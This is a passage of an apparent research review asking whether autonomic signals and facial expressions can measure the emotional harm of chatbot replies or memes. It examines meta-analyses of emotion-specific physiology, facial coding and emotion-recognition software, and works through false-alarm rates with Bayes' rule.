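Anger and fear look the same in the three signals a wearable device is most likely to record. In Kreibig's review, they differ in total peripheral resistance, the blood vessels' resistance to blood flow, which generally rises in anger and falls in fear. Researchers estimate it from chest electrodes and a blood pressure reading, so a wristband that records only pulse and skin conductance would miss the difference. Kreibig criticises the reliance on such "convenience measures" and counts 23 publications that used only heart rate and electrodermal activity.

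Kreibig divides disgust and sadness into subtypes because studies of each emotion disagreed, and the results seemed to depend on what people saw. Pictures of dirty toilets or maggots on food tended to speed up the heart, while pictures of bloody injuries slowed it. Films about an approaching loss, such as a man talking to his dying sister, raised heart rate and skin conductance. Films about a loss that had already occurred, such as the death of Bambi's mother, usually lowered both. Responses also depended on whether the viewer cried. Kreibig's explanation is that a word like "sadness" covers several related states that involve different judgments of the situation. For example, someone facing a loss still has reason to act, but can do nothing about it once it has happened.

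Emotions plausibly have distinct autonomic patterns, which would matter for a harm metric. Skin conductance rose in most of the emotions Kreibig reviewed, including amusement, but fell in contentment, relief and sadness about a past loss. A metric that treats higher skin conductance as greater harm would give the same low score to a reply that leaves someone grieving and one that comforts her.

If researchers can divide an emotion into new subtypes whenever results conflict, no result can count against the claim that emotions have distinct autonomic patterns. The subtypes become testable once researchers define them in advance and predict, for example, that a new film about a past loss will slow viewers' heart rates. Kreibig presents many of the patterns as tentative and as a guide for future studies.

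Another weakness is that Kreibig recorded the direction of each effect but not its size, and gave every study equal weight. If three studies of ten people each found a rise and two studies of 200 people each found a fall, Kreibig would report a rise.

One of Kreibig's exceptions is that the heart rate response to anger depends on how the anger is induced. Heart rate usually rose when experimenters harassed participants or had them recall personal events. It fell when participants looked at pictures of angry faces or watched films meant to cause anger, and the pictures also lowered skin conductance. Kreibig suggests that the response to angry faces may be fear. A chatbot that insults its user might resemble the harassing experimenter, while a meme that insults someone else may be closer to the pictures, so two kinds of harmful content that are both said to cause "anger" could change heart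 rate in opposite directions.

### A meta-analysis of 202 studies

The main rival to basic emotion theory is the theory of constructed emotion, associated with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. In this theory, an emotion category is a varied set of instances that people group together because they serve a similar purpose. The body responds to what a situation requires, and the brain uses concepts learned from past experience to interpret the response as anger or fear. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or smile, and each of these needs different support from the heart and lungs. The theory therefore predicts that autonomic responses vary a lot within each emotion and overlap a lot between emotions.

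*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of the two theories, combining 202 laboratory studies. Its senior authors were Barrett and Karen Quigley, who had also reviewed the evidence in 2014. The researchers calculated how many standard deviations each signal moved from baseline while participants experienced an emotion. They then used a multilevel meta-analysis, which gives larger studies more weight and accounts for cases where several results come from the same participants.

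In the table, an asterisk marks an average change that differs reliably from zero. The last column shows heterogeneity, the share of the variation among heart-rate results that reflects real differences between them rather than chance.

| Induced state | Heart rate | Heart rate variability | Skin conductance level | Skin conductance responses | Heterogeneity in heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
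| Anger | 0.52* | −0.18 | 0.19 | 0.45* | 65% |
| Fear | 0.49* | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.61* | 83% |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25* | 0.48* | None detected |
| Happiness | 0.33* | 0.19 | 0.35* | 0.50* | 34% |
| Sadness | 0.36* | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.45* | 46% |
| Neutral | 0.21 | −0.09 | −0.13 | 0.15 | None detected |

Skin conductance responses separated emotional from neutral material fairly well, but they were about as large in happiness as in fear or disgust. Skin conductance level rose reliably in happiness and disgust, but not in fear or anger. Heart rate variability did not change reliably in any condition. The two sadness figures with asterisks may be unreliable. The paper prints each with exactly the same estimate and confidence interval as another entry based on a different number of people, which suggests a copying error.

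Breathing rate showed the largest average changes, at 1.47 for anger and 0.91 for fear, compared with 0.47 for happiness and 0.41 for sadness. However, the anger average came from only five results and the fear average from only six, and heterogeneity exceeded 90% in both.

Across the 35 combinations of emotion and signal with enough data, 22 showed a reliable average change, and 16 had moderate or substantial heterogeneity. The abstract gives slightly different proportions. Siegel and colleagues also pooled all signals to estimate how widely the true effects varied. If the effects follow a bell curve, those estimates imply that about one in eight anger effects and one in four fear effects run in the opposite direction from the average. Some of this spread, particularly for fear, will reflect differences between signals. Even so, an average rise in a signal during fear does not reliably predict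 how it will change in a new setting.

#### Induction method and publication bias

Siegel and colleagues tested whether results differed because the studies used different methods to induce emotions, such as films, music or memories. The method had no significant effect for anger, fear, happiness or sadness, and there were too few results to test disgust. A wider set of study features, including the presence of other people, explained 3% of the variation for fear and none for the other emotions.

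This finding does little to distinguish between the two theories, although it seems to be a serious problem for anyone who blames the variation on method. Siegel and colleagues had stated in advance that both theories predict weak effects of this kind. Basic emotion theory predicts them because a strongly induced emotion should look the same everywhere, and their own theory predicts them because few studies deliberately vary the details of a situation. The large amount of unexplained variation is harder for basic emotion theory to explain, since it predicts only a small spread around each pattern.

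Published studies may also exaggerate the changes, because journals prefer significant results. Siegel and colleagues modelled severe selection of this sort and found that the average effect would fall from 0.51 to 0.35 for anger, from 0.47 to 0.35 for fear, and from 0.30 to 0.14 for sadness. These figures rest on an assumed amount of bias and don't measure the actual amount. A second method, which estimates the results of missing studies and adds them to the data, reduced the average for fear from 0.40 to 0.14 but raised the average for anger from 0.48 to 0.62. The abstract's statement that correcting for publication bias reduced the effects is therefore too simple.

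#### How far the findings support constructed emotion

Siegel and colleagues conclude that an emotion category is more like a population of varied instances than a fingerprint. They compare an average autonomic pattern to the average American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014 although no actual family did. They also acknowledge that they could not directly test their theory that emotions are constructed. A direct test would vary what a situation demands of people while keeping the emotion the same, and check whether bodily responses change with the demands. The meta-analysis is stronger evidence against simple fingerprints than for constructed emotion, because many theories could accommodate that much unexplained variation.

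### Replies to the meta-analysis

The most specific reply to the meta-analysis is that it had little data on peripheral resistance, the measure behind Kreibig's main contrast between anger and fear. It included eight such results for anger and only one for fear. Siegel and colleagues argue that 397 results for the two emotions should have been enough to detect a difference. That is true for heart rate and blood pressure, which supplied most of the data, but not for peripheral resistance. Siegel and colleagues accept that they cannot entirely rule out differences in less common measures, but they doubt that more data would reveal a fingerprint.

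Another reply is that the meta-analysis mixed subtypes of the same emotion. If disgust at contamination speeds up the heart and disgust at injury slows it down, the two could average out to the heart rate change of 0.07 found for disgust. But the 12 results behind that average varied less than chance alone would usually produce, which is evidence against their combining two strong and opposite effects, though with so few results a moderate difference could still go unnoticed. The reply fits sadness better, because its heart rate results did vary.

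Robert Levenson, a co-author of the 1983 experiment, has argued that laboratory emotions may be too weak to produce the patterns that occur in real life. Siegel and colleagues rated how rigorously each study induced its emotion and found that the ratings made no significant difference. They add that nobody has an objective way to establish that a "real" emotion has occurred, because facial movements, autonomic responses and vocalisations do not reliably go together, and they cite Quigley and Barrett's review among others. This problem affects both sides of the debate, since researchers who cannot verify the emotion cannot tell whether variation within "anger" is a feature of anger or a result of including people who weren't angry.

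The length of the averaging period may also matter. According to *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022), theories that treat emotions as adaptive functions hold that emotions last only seconds. Many studies average signals over 30 or 60 seconds, which could blur a short pattern. However, Kreibig checked for this and found no sign that the length of the period affected the reported patterns.

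### What pattern classifiers add

A combination of signals might identify an emotion even if no single signal does. A pattern classifier is software trained on labelled recordings to identify emotions from such combinations in new recordings.

Siegel and colleagues built a classifier from their own data, using 241 sets of study results. They trained it on nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every case. It chose the right label, out of five emotions and neutral, in 76 cases (31.5%). That is only one more than a program that always answered "anger" would have got right, because 75 of the cases (31.1%) were anger. Random guessing among the six labels would be right 16.7% of the time. The classifier recognised only four of the 37 fear cases.

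This result is weak evidence against specificity as well. The classifier used study averages rather than recordings from individuals, and more than half the values were missing, so the researchers estimated them. A pattern could exist in individual recordings and disappear in data like these.

Classifiers trained within a single experiment have done better. Stephens and colleagues in 2010, and Kragel and LaBar in 2013, identified combinations of autonomic signals that distinguished emotions induced by films and music. If the test recordings come from the same people as the training recordings, the classifier may be relying on patterns peculiar to those people. If they come from new people who watch the same films, it may be recognising responses to a film's pace or soundtrack. A stricter test uses new people and new ways of inducing the emotion. According to Siegel and colleagues, the two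 experiments found inconsistent patterns even though they used the same stimuli and methods, which gave a stable pattern a good chance of reappearing. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) describes the same inconsistency across autonomic studies in general, and across brain-imaging studies.

The choice of labels affects the results. *Emotion recognition based on the temporal patterns of electroencephalogram signals* (2026) notes that sorting recordings into named emotions produces different decision boundaries than sorting them by pleasantness. When Siegel and colleagues had software group their data without labels, the groups had almost no relation to the emotion categories.

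Identifying emotions with above-chance accuracy would not prove that they have autonomic fingerprints, because a classifier needs only a difference between averages. Suppose heart rate rises by an average of 6 beats per minute in anger and 2 in sadness, with a standard deviation of 8 in both. If the two emotions were equally common, labeling rises above 4 as anger and everything else as sadness would be right 60% of the time, even though heart rate would fall in 23% of angry episodes. Six independent signals with the same difference would raise accuracy to 73%, but only about a fifth of angry episodes would show a rise in all six. Basic emotion theorists could cite the 73% as evidence of a pattern, and constructionists could reply that most instances of anger do not show it.

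Siegel and colleagues would accept that an emotion has a distinct autonomic pattern if a very similar pattern recurred across situations, people and studies, and if its elements were present in the individual instances. A harm metric does not need to meet the second condition. It can be useful without revealing the nature of anger, but it must stay accurate with new readers and new content, where autonomic patterns have so far been least dependable.

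### What each side would accept in a harm metric

Kreibig and Stemmler could support a metric that combined many signals, including breathing and peripheral resistance, to detect a precisely described state such as anger at being insulted. They would want its developers to control posture, temperature and mental demands, and to verify the emotion separately. They would not accept a conclusion based on a single jump in skin conductance.

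Constructionists would reject a universal anger score but might accept a personal one. Siegel and colleagues suggest that software might learn to identify one person's emotions from autonomic signals if researchers sampled that person's experiences repeatedly in daily life. For the volunteer with the break-up, researchers would first need to collect many recordings along with her own reports of how she felt. The software might then track her reactions over time, but it could not rate a chatbot's replies for people it had not been trained on.

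A less ambitious metric would look for threat or stress in general, without distinguishing fear, anger and disgust. Both sides of the debate offer some support for this. In the full 1983 data, only the contrast between positive and negative emotions held up. Jang and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that found more consistent patterns for pleasant and unpleasant emotions than for particular emotions. Kreibig cautions that those analyses compared several negative emotions with happiness alone, which may have biased the result. Barrett, whom Kreibig quotes as doubting that emotions have unique autonomic signatures, accepted in 2006 that autonomic patterns may follow broader conditions such as threat and challenge.

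Siegel and colleagues excluded studies labelled "stress" unless the task clearly matched one emotion, and left questions about pleasantness and arousal for a separate report, so they did not test a general stress pattern. Their averages still give some reason to doubt such a pattern, because skin conductance responses in happiness (0.50) fell between those in disgust (0.48) and fear (0.61). The heart rate averages for fear (0.49) and happiness (0.33) were further apart, but their confidence intervals overlapped widely.

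*Are you afraid?* (2026) reports brain and autonomic patterns shared by all its frightening scenes, along with responses unique to each scene. This suggests that fear responses to different threats may have some elements in common. However, the study compared the scenes with a resting baseline, so it does not show that the shared patterns are specific to fear. Exciting or demanding scenes might produce them too.

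*The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* (2023) associates fear, anxiety and anger mainly with sympathetic activity, but sadness, like relief and contentment, mainly with parasympathetic activity. A general threat score built on sympathetic activity might therefore detect a frightening reply but miss one that leaves the reader hopeless.

It is also uncertain how closely any autonomic score would follow what people feel. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, note that earlier experiments found little agreement between feelings and autonomic responses. They suspected this was partly because those experiments had mostly examined one signal at a time or analysed feelings and signals separately, so they analysed heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size together with 51 participants' reports of their feelings.

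*A neural signature for the subjective experience of threat anticipation under uncertainty* (2024) describes a pattern of brain activity that predicts how anxious people feel while they wait for something unpleasant. In 65 people, the pattern's predictions correlated at 0.56 with reported anxiety but at only 0.22 with skin conductance level. A general threat pattern may therefore be easier to detect with brain imaging than with skin conductance, which an evaluator of chatbot replies would most likely measure.

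## Whether facial movements identify emotions

A webcam can record a face without electrodes, and several companies sell software that turns the video into scores for anger, sadness or happiness. If those scores were accurate, an evaluator could film the volunteer as she read the chatbot's reply about her break-up and learn which emotion she felt. Heart rate and skin conductance cannot show this. As with autonomic patterns, basic emotion theorists expect each emotion to have a typical expression, while constructionists expect expressions to vary widely with the situation.

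### From muscle movements to emotion words

The standard method for describing facial movements is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. It divides expressions into action units, each the visible effect of one muscle or a small group of muscles contracting. Action unit 4, for example, is a lowering of the brows, and action unit 12 is a pulling back of the lip corners. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reports that coders need many weeks of training, after which experts' agreement on individual units approaches 0.80. Facial electromyography is more sensitive, but studies have usually recorded six muscles at most, and the review found none that measured natural facial movement outside a laboratory.

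FACS contains no emotion words. Action unit 4 means that the brows came down, whatever the reason. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* explains that inferring emotions requires a separate resource, such as EMFACS, which matches combinations of action units to emotions. The table shows the EMFACS combinations that Barrett and colleagues reproduce, using one version where there are several. The last two rows instead come from a 2019 list by the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues.

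| Label | Action units | Movements |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | Brows lowered, upper lids raised, lids and lips tightened |
| Disgust | 10 | Upper lip raised |
| Fear | 1, 2, 5 | Brows and upper lids raised |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled back |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15, 17 | Inner brows raised and drawn together, lip corners lowered, chin raised |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Brows and upper lids raised, jaw dropped |
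| Confusion | 4, 7, 56 | Brows lowered, lids tightened, head tilted |
| Shame | 54, 64 | Head and eyes lowered |

Some of these combinations are very similar. Fear and surprise differ only in whether the jaw drops, and the combination for shame also occurs when people read a phone. The lists also differ. Barrett and colleagues compare five descriptions of an angry face, from Darwin's in 1872 to Keltner's in 2019, and only action unit 4 appears in all five.

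To build software that reports emotions directly, developers usually have annotators choose an emotion word for each picture or video of a face, then train a model to reproduce those choices. The annotators seldom know what the person felt, so a high anger score means that annotators would probably call the face angry.

How much people agree on the emotion a face shows depends on the response options. Barrett and colleagues report moderate to strong agreement when people in industrialised countries choose from a short list of emotion words, but only weak to moderate agreement when they answer freely. In one experiment, participants described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled" after hearing stories that suited those words.

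Researchers can also label a facial movement by assuming that the situation causes a certain emotion. In a 1983 study, experimenters gave babies a cookie and then took it away, and the babies scowled. The researchers interpreted the scowl as anger, but members of the team later concluded that such movements reflected unpleasantness and distress more generally. This is less of a problem for a harm metric than for a theory of anger, because an evaluator might only need to detect distress of any kind.

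### How often people scowl when angry

Inferring anger from a scowl is a reverse inference, and Barrett and colleagues propose four criteria for justifying it. Reliability requires that people scowl in a large share of the moments when they are angry. Medical researchers call this sensitivity, and it differs from the test-retest reliability of a sensor. Specificity requires that people rarely scowl when they are not angry. Generalisability requires that both patterns hold across studies, situations and cultures. Validity, in a narrower sense than construct validity, requires independent evidence that the person was angry. For reliability and specificity, Barrett and colleagues treat rates of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

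People usually do not scowl when they are angry. In a 2019 announcement by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Barrett's later essay in Scientific American, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives about 35%, including partial scowls. Angry people may also cry, smile or widen their eyes.

Barrett says that people also scowl when they are not angry, such as when concentrating, but gives no rate. Most of the studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed did not report how often an expression appeared without the expected emotion. An evaluator would need that number to estimate how likely a scowling reader is to be angry. If a reader is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 25% of those moments, the probability that she is angry when she scowls depends heavily on how often she scowls when she is not angry.

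| How often she scowls when not angry | Probability that a scowl indicates anger |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 87% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 10% | 12% |

Even if people scowl in only 25% of angry moments, a scowl can be good evidence of anger, provided they almost never scowl for other reasons. An evaluator relying on scowls would still miss three-quarters of angry moments. But if people often scowl while thinking, most scowls will be false alarms.

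Smiles illustrate the problem with specificity. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were not happy deliberately produced a Duchenne smile, the combination of action units 6 and 12 that many researchers have regarded as a sign of genuine happiness. They also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, and whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

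Evidence on generalisability is even more limited. Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotions in small, remote societies. There is some evidence on how people in such societies interpret faces. For example, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently took the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers associate with fear as a sign that someone intended to attack.

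The validity criterion is the hardest to meet because, as with autonomic patterns, researchers have no objective way to confirm that someone is angry. Most studies therefore compare facial movements with participants' self-reports, observers' judgments or the researchers' assumptions about the situation.

### A meta-analysis and a reply

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of the six emotions in three ways. When they counted only complete expressions coded with FACS, an emotion and its predicted expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13. When they also included partial expressions and other coding systems, the rate rose to 0.23. The average correlation between the intensity of a reported emotion and that of its predicted expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise,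 and results varied between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

Counting partial expressions makes an emotion easier to detect, but it probably also increases false alarms. Someone reading a difficult sentence could easily lower their brows, but they are unlikely to also raise their upper lids and tighten their lips, as in a complete angry face.

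A 2023 comment on the meta-analysis, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It calculates that the association may be 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and that it is larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review that cites both papers, describes the relationship as above chance but weak and variable.

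Both sides can be right, because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is a respectable result for a theory that predicts some link between emotions and faces, but it is much less useful for judging one person. If the intensities of emotion and expression both followed a bell curve, an evaluator who used someone's expression to guess whether their emotion was stronger or weaker than average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Expressions averaged over hundreds of readers could still help to compare two chatbots, if systematic errors were small.

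### Expressions beyond the six emotions

The six standard expressions may poorly describe how people's faces move. If so, that partly explains the low rates in the meta-analysis, and faces could contain more information about emotion than those rates suggest.

Keltner and colleagues argue that there are more than 20 distinct expressions, many of which involve the head, hands, posture or voice as well as the face. Some of the evidence comes from a 2018 study in which Cordaro and colleagues asked students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to show how they would express 22 emotions. The researchers identified an international core pattern for each. However, the students were posing, so the patterns may describe shared beliefs about expressions rather than what faces do during emotions. Barrett and colleagues found that poses from this study and another matched the standard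 descriptions considerably better than spontaneous expressions did.

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate faces from photographs and rate what each expression conveyed. A neural network found 28 dimensions in their answers. This is evidence that people see much more in faces than six emotions, but it concerns what they think expressions mean. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* is more relevant to a harm metric because it relates faces to emotional experience. It describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, based on 45,231 videos of people's reactions.

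Expressions can also follow feelings fairly closely within one person. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis players, the intensity of positive feelings after winning a point correlated at 0.58 with the intensity of positive expressions. The correlation for negative feelings and expressions after losing a point was 0.64. Both are about twice the average in the meta-analysis. However, they only concern positive or negative emotion in general, and they come from players who were facing an opponent and had little reason to sit still.

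### Six million videos

The largest study on Keltner's side of the debate is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020). It examined whether people in different parts of the world make similar faces in similar situations, such as weddings and sports matches.

The researchers began by training a neural network to label expressions. English-speaking raters in India made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains that the raters chose from 28 categories and received no training, examples or definitions, because the aim was to capture how an average person would perceive an expression. The researchers kept the 16 categories on which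 the network performed best.

They then applied the network to three million public videos filmed on mobile phones, while other software identified the situation from each video's images, title and description. Faces that the network labelled as amusement appeared more often in videos of practical jokes, awe with fireworks, and triumph with sporting events. Because a smiling face might have influenced how the software classified the situation, the researchers repeated the analysis on another three million videos, using only the text to identify the situation, and found a similar but slightly weaker pattern. The 12 world regions shared about 70% of the associations between expressions and situations. That figure measures how similar the regions were, not how accurately the network identified emotions.

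Barrett objects that the raters all came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of physical descriptions such as "scowl". The raters also watched whole clips with one face highlighted, so a glimpse of fireworks could have led them to choose "awe". This objection affects the names of the expressions more than the main result. If the researchers had called awe "pattern 7", they would still have found it to be more common at fireworks displays in many parts of the world. Random facial movements could not produce such a consistent association.

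Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. In a report by Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley, Keltner said that the result supports Darwin's theory that facial expression of emotion is universal. Cowen was more cautious and told Scientific American that the researchers did not claim to infer feelings from facial movements. The psychologist Jeffrey Cohn, who reviewed the paper for the journal, said that the result was far from establishing what any particular expression means.

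An evaluator could use the same design without naming any emotions, by checking whether some facial pattern appears more often when people read replies that independent evidence has shown to be harmful. Such a pattern might help compare large sets of replies. But an association found across millions of videos can be much too weak to identify one harmful reply from one reader's face. People also choose which videos of themselves to make public, and may leave out those in which they look hurt or blank.

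### How well software performs

Emotion software can miss a facial movement, or detect it but misinterpret it. Barrett and colleagues report that programs for detecting action units agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition that used everyday images, accuracy was below 83%, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed movements and false detections, was below 0.65 out of 1. Newer programs may well detect movements better, but that would not help them interpret what they detect.

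Much of the data used to train facial expression recognition software consists of posed expressions. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) reports that early researchers used posed laboratory photographs as benchmarks, and that methods from that period performed only modestly on unconstrained images. Researchers have since moved to large pretrained models and more varied data, but *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) states that most databases still contain posed expressions. It explains that deliberate and spontaneous movements mainly use different nerve pathways and may differ in appearance and timing, so software trained on posed faces may be less reliable in everyday use.

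*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found no consistent method for identifying posed pictures across all emotions. It counted a smile as posed if action unit 6 was missing, and for other expressions relied on clues such as a plain background or a recognisable actor. The smile rule would misclassify the deliberate Duchenne smiles in the experiments that Barrett and colleagues cite.

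Posed faces are not always stereotyped either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

*FRAME VR* (2026) found that a classifier performed poorly on both spontaneous and posed expressions. On 5,314 spontaneous expressions from people watching films in virtual reality, it chose the correct label from six emotions 32.2% of the time. Its F1 score, averaged so that rare emotions counted as much as common ones, was 0.146, whereas random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.167. On 1,421 posed sequences from another data set, its accuracy was 32.4%. The classifier had no additional training on posed faces, so this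 result doesn't show how well software designed for them would do.

In the same test, a model that used only the viewing schedule predicted the emotion label correctly 70.3% of the time, probably because different parts of the schedule tended to go with different emotions. A model that used both the schedule and the face reached only 43.3%. A better combined model could presumably have matched the schedule-only model by giving the face no weight, so some of the loss must come from how the researchers combined the two.

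The result still raises a concern about incremental validity. An evaluator of chatbot replies already knows which reply is on the screen, just as the schedule model used the viewer's position in the programme. Recording readers' faces is worthwhile only if the facial data improve on predictions from the text. Software that appears to read emotions may only be recognising which content people were looking at.

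### The face of someone reading alone

According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, whether an emotion comes with an expression depends on the advantages and disadvantages, over evolutionary history, of displaying it to others. A parent's look of fear, for example, can warn a child about a dangerous animal. Most people read chatbot replies and memes alone, where an expression can't warn anyone, so they have less reason to show what they feel.

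People who watch films in experiments often show little of what they report feeling. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* tested whether viewers' emotion ratings predicted each of 20 facial action units. The ratings predicted only the inner brow raiser, the lid tightener and the upper lip raiser, and about one of 20 tests would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which participants watched the scene in *The Shining* where a man attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Only one of the 14 people who reported only disgust showed the predicted expression, and none of the 11 who reported surprise did. Both people who reported fear showed the predicted expression, but two people are too few to support any conclusion.

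A reader's face may stay almost still when a reply upsets her, and software that treats a neutral face as a sign of harmless content would miss her distress. A volunteer in a test might respond to a chatbot partly as she would to a person, and knowing that a camera is filming her could also make her react as if someone were watching. Her expressions in the test might then differ from those she makes at home, where no one is recording.

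When reading, people also lower their brows to concentrate and tighten their eyelids to squint at small print, even if they aren't upset. These movements are action units 4 and 7, which together make up the international core pattern for anger in the study by Cordaro and colleagues. With a head tilt, they match Keltner's combination for confusion. A chatbot's careful but complicated explanation of a medical test could therefore produce a higher anger score than a short, cruel answer.

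Smiles can instead lead researchers to underestimate harm. A man who enjoys a sexist meme may raise his cheeks and pull back the corners of his lips, which EMFACS would classify as happiness. The classification may be correct, but it measures his amusement, not the meme's effect on the women it demeans. A score that treated smiles as evidence of harmlessness would rate offensive jokes as safer the more they amused people who shared the prejudice.

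A smile may not indicate enjoyment. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which a frustrating task and a delightful one both made participants smile. Keltner's combination for embarrassment also includes action unit 12, with a lowered head and averted eyes. A woman who sees the meme on a colleague's screen might smile out of embarrassment or to avoid an argument, and software that analyzed only her mouth would record that she liked it.

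## Arousal, novelty and mental effort as rival explanations

To infer distress from a signal in the face, skin or heart, an evaluator has to know what else could have produced it. In 1990 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary published a classification of signals that makes this requirement explicit. Richter and Slade (2017), in *Interpretation of Physiological Indicators of Motivation*, explain that the classification depends on how many mental states change the signal and whether the link between state and signal holds in every context.

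| | Holds in a particular context | Holds in every context |
|---|---|---|
| Several states change the signal | Outcome | Concomitant |
| Only one state changes the signal | Marker | Invariant |

In one experiment, frown muscle activity increased as a leg exercise became harder, which makes this activity an outcome of effort. If it increased with effort in many other settings, it would be a concomitant. It can't be an invariant, because mood changes it too.

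Only markers and invariants allow researchers to infer a state directly from a signal, and Richter and Slade know of no physiological measure shown to be either. They consider it premature to infer even emotional arousal from skin conductance, and inferring distress would require a much stronger claim. Such evidence is scarce partly because few researchers want to spend years showing that a signal does not respond to states that don't interest them, and such work is hard to fund. For example, some evidence suggests that feeling threatened produces a certain pattern of blood flow and vessel resistance, and other researchers have used this pattern to identify athletes who feel threatened by a competition. Richter and Slade found no comprehensive research on whether stress, effort, anger or competitiveness produces the same pattern.

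Outcomes and concomitants are still useful for testing theories. If two theories predict different heart rates in the same experiment, measuring heart rate can help decide between them, even if it doesn't establish what any one participant felt.

### How often a flagged reply is harmful

An evaluator can manage with less than a marker. As with scowls and anger, much depends on how often the signal appears for other reasons, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

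probability that a flagged reply is harmful = (share of replies that are harmful × detection rate) ÷ share of all replies that are flagged

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a skin conductance score flags 80% of the harmful replies and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag 40 of the 50 harmful ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about 17% of the flagged replies (40 of 230) would be harmful.

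If the harmless replies are as exciting as the harmful ones, the score might flag 60% of the harmless replies, or 570, along with the same 40 harmful ones. Only about 7% of the flagged replies would then be harmful, even though the sensor is no worse than before and still detects 80% of the harmful replies.

The false alarm rate therefore depends on the content as well as the equipment. If a fifth of the harmless replies in a test set are exciting, with a false alarm rate of 60%, and the rest are dull, with a rate of 10%, the overall rate is 20%. A developer who validated the score on that set and then used it on a chatbot that writes thrillers would get a false alarm rate far above 20%.

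By Bayes' rule, a harmful reply would have to be 19 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger an alarm for half of the score's alarms to be correct. If the score detected 80% of harmful replies, it could falsely flag no more than about 4% of harmless ones.

### Arousal

Emotion researchers use pictures that large groups of people have rated for pleasantness and arousal, so they can compare pleasant and unpleasant content of similar intensity. *Emotion and motivation I* (2001) reports that pictures of threat, violent death and erotica produced the largest skin conductance responses and slowed the heart the most. A harm score based on either signal would have grouped erotica with violent death.

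In *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008) showed 27 students 96 greyscale pictures of people for six seconds each. The pictures were divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant sets with the same average brightness. The students' pupils first shrank in response to the light, but from about two seconds on they were wider for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. Among the pictures with the highest arousal ratings, pleasant and unpleasant ones had similar effects on both pupil size and skin conductance. The two signals also tended to respond to the same pictures, so an evaluator who recorded both could not treat them as independent evidence of distress.

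An experiment with 27 people could have missed a modest difference. Across all the pictures, the difference in pupil size between pleasant and unpleasant ones had a p-value of 0.09, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. *As Far as the Eye Can See* did find wider pupils for unpleasant material, but cautions that the unpleasant pictures and sounds also had higher arousal ratings.

In Bradley and colleagues' experiment, unpleasant pictures rated low in arousal raised skin conductance no more than neutral pictures did, so a sensor could also miss low-arousal distress.

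Longer recordings do not remove the ambiguity. In *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, Brouwer, van Wouwe and colleagues (2013) presented 11 people with two-minute blocks of pictures, sounds or both. Skin conductance and heart rate variability both rose with arousal. Earlier studies had mostly linked fear and work stress to lower heart rate variability. A researcher who took low variability as a sign of distress would therefore have concluded that the more arousing blocks calmed people.

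### Novelty and the order of presentation

Ivan Pavlov observed that animals turn their eyes and ears towards anything new. Bradley, Keil and Lang (2012), in *Orienting and Emotional Perception*, describe this as a "what is it" response. The Soviet psychophysiologist Evgeny Sokolov later explained it by proposing that the brain builds a model of recent events and compares each new event with it. A mismatch sets off the orienting response, a brief bodily reaction to anything new or significant. The palms sweat, the pupils widen and the heart usually slows. Each repetition makes the model more accurate and the response smaller, a decline called habituation.

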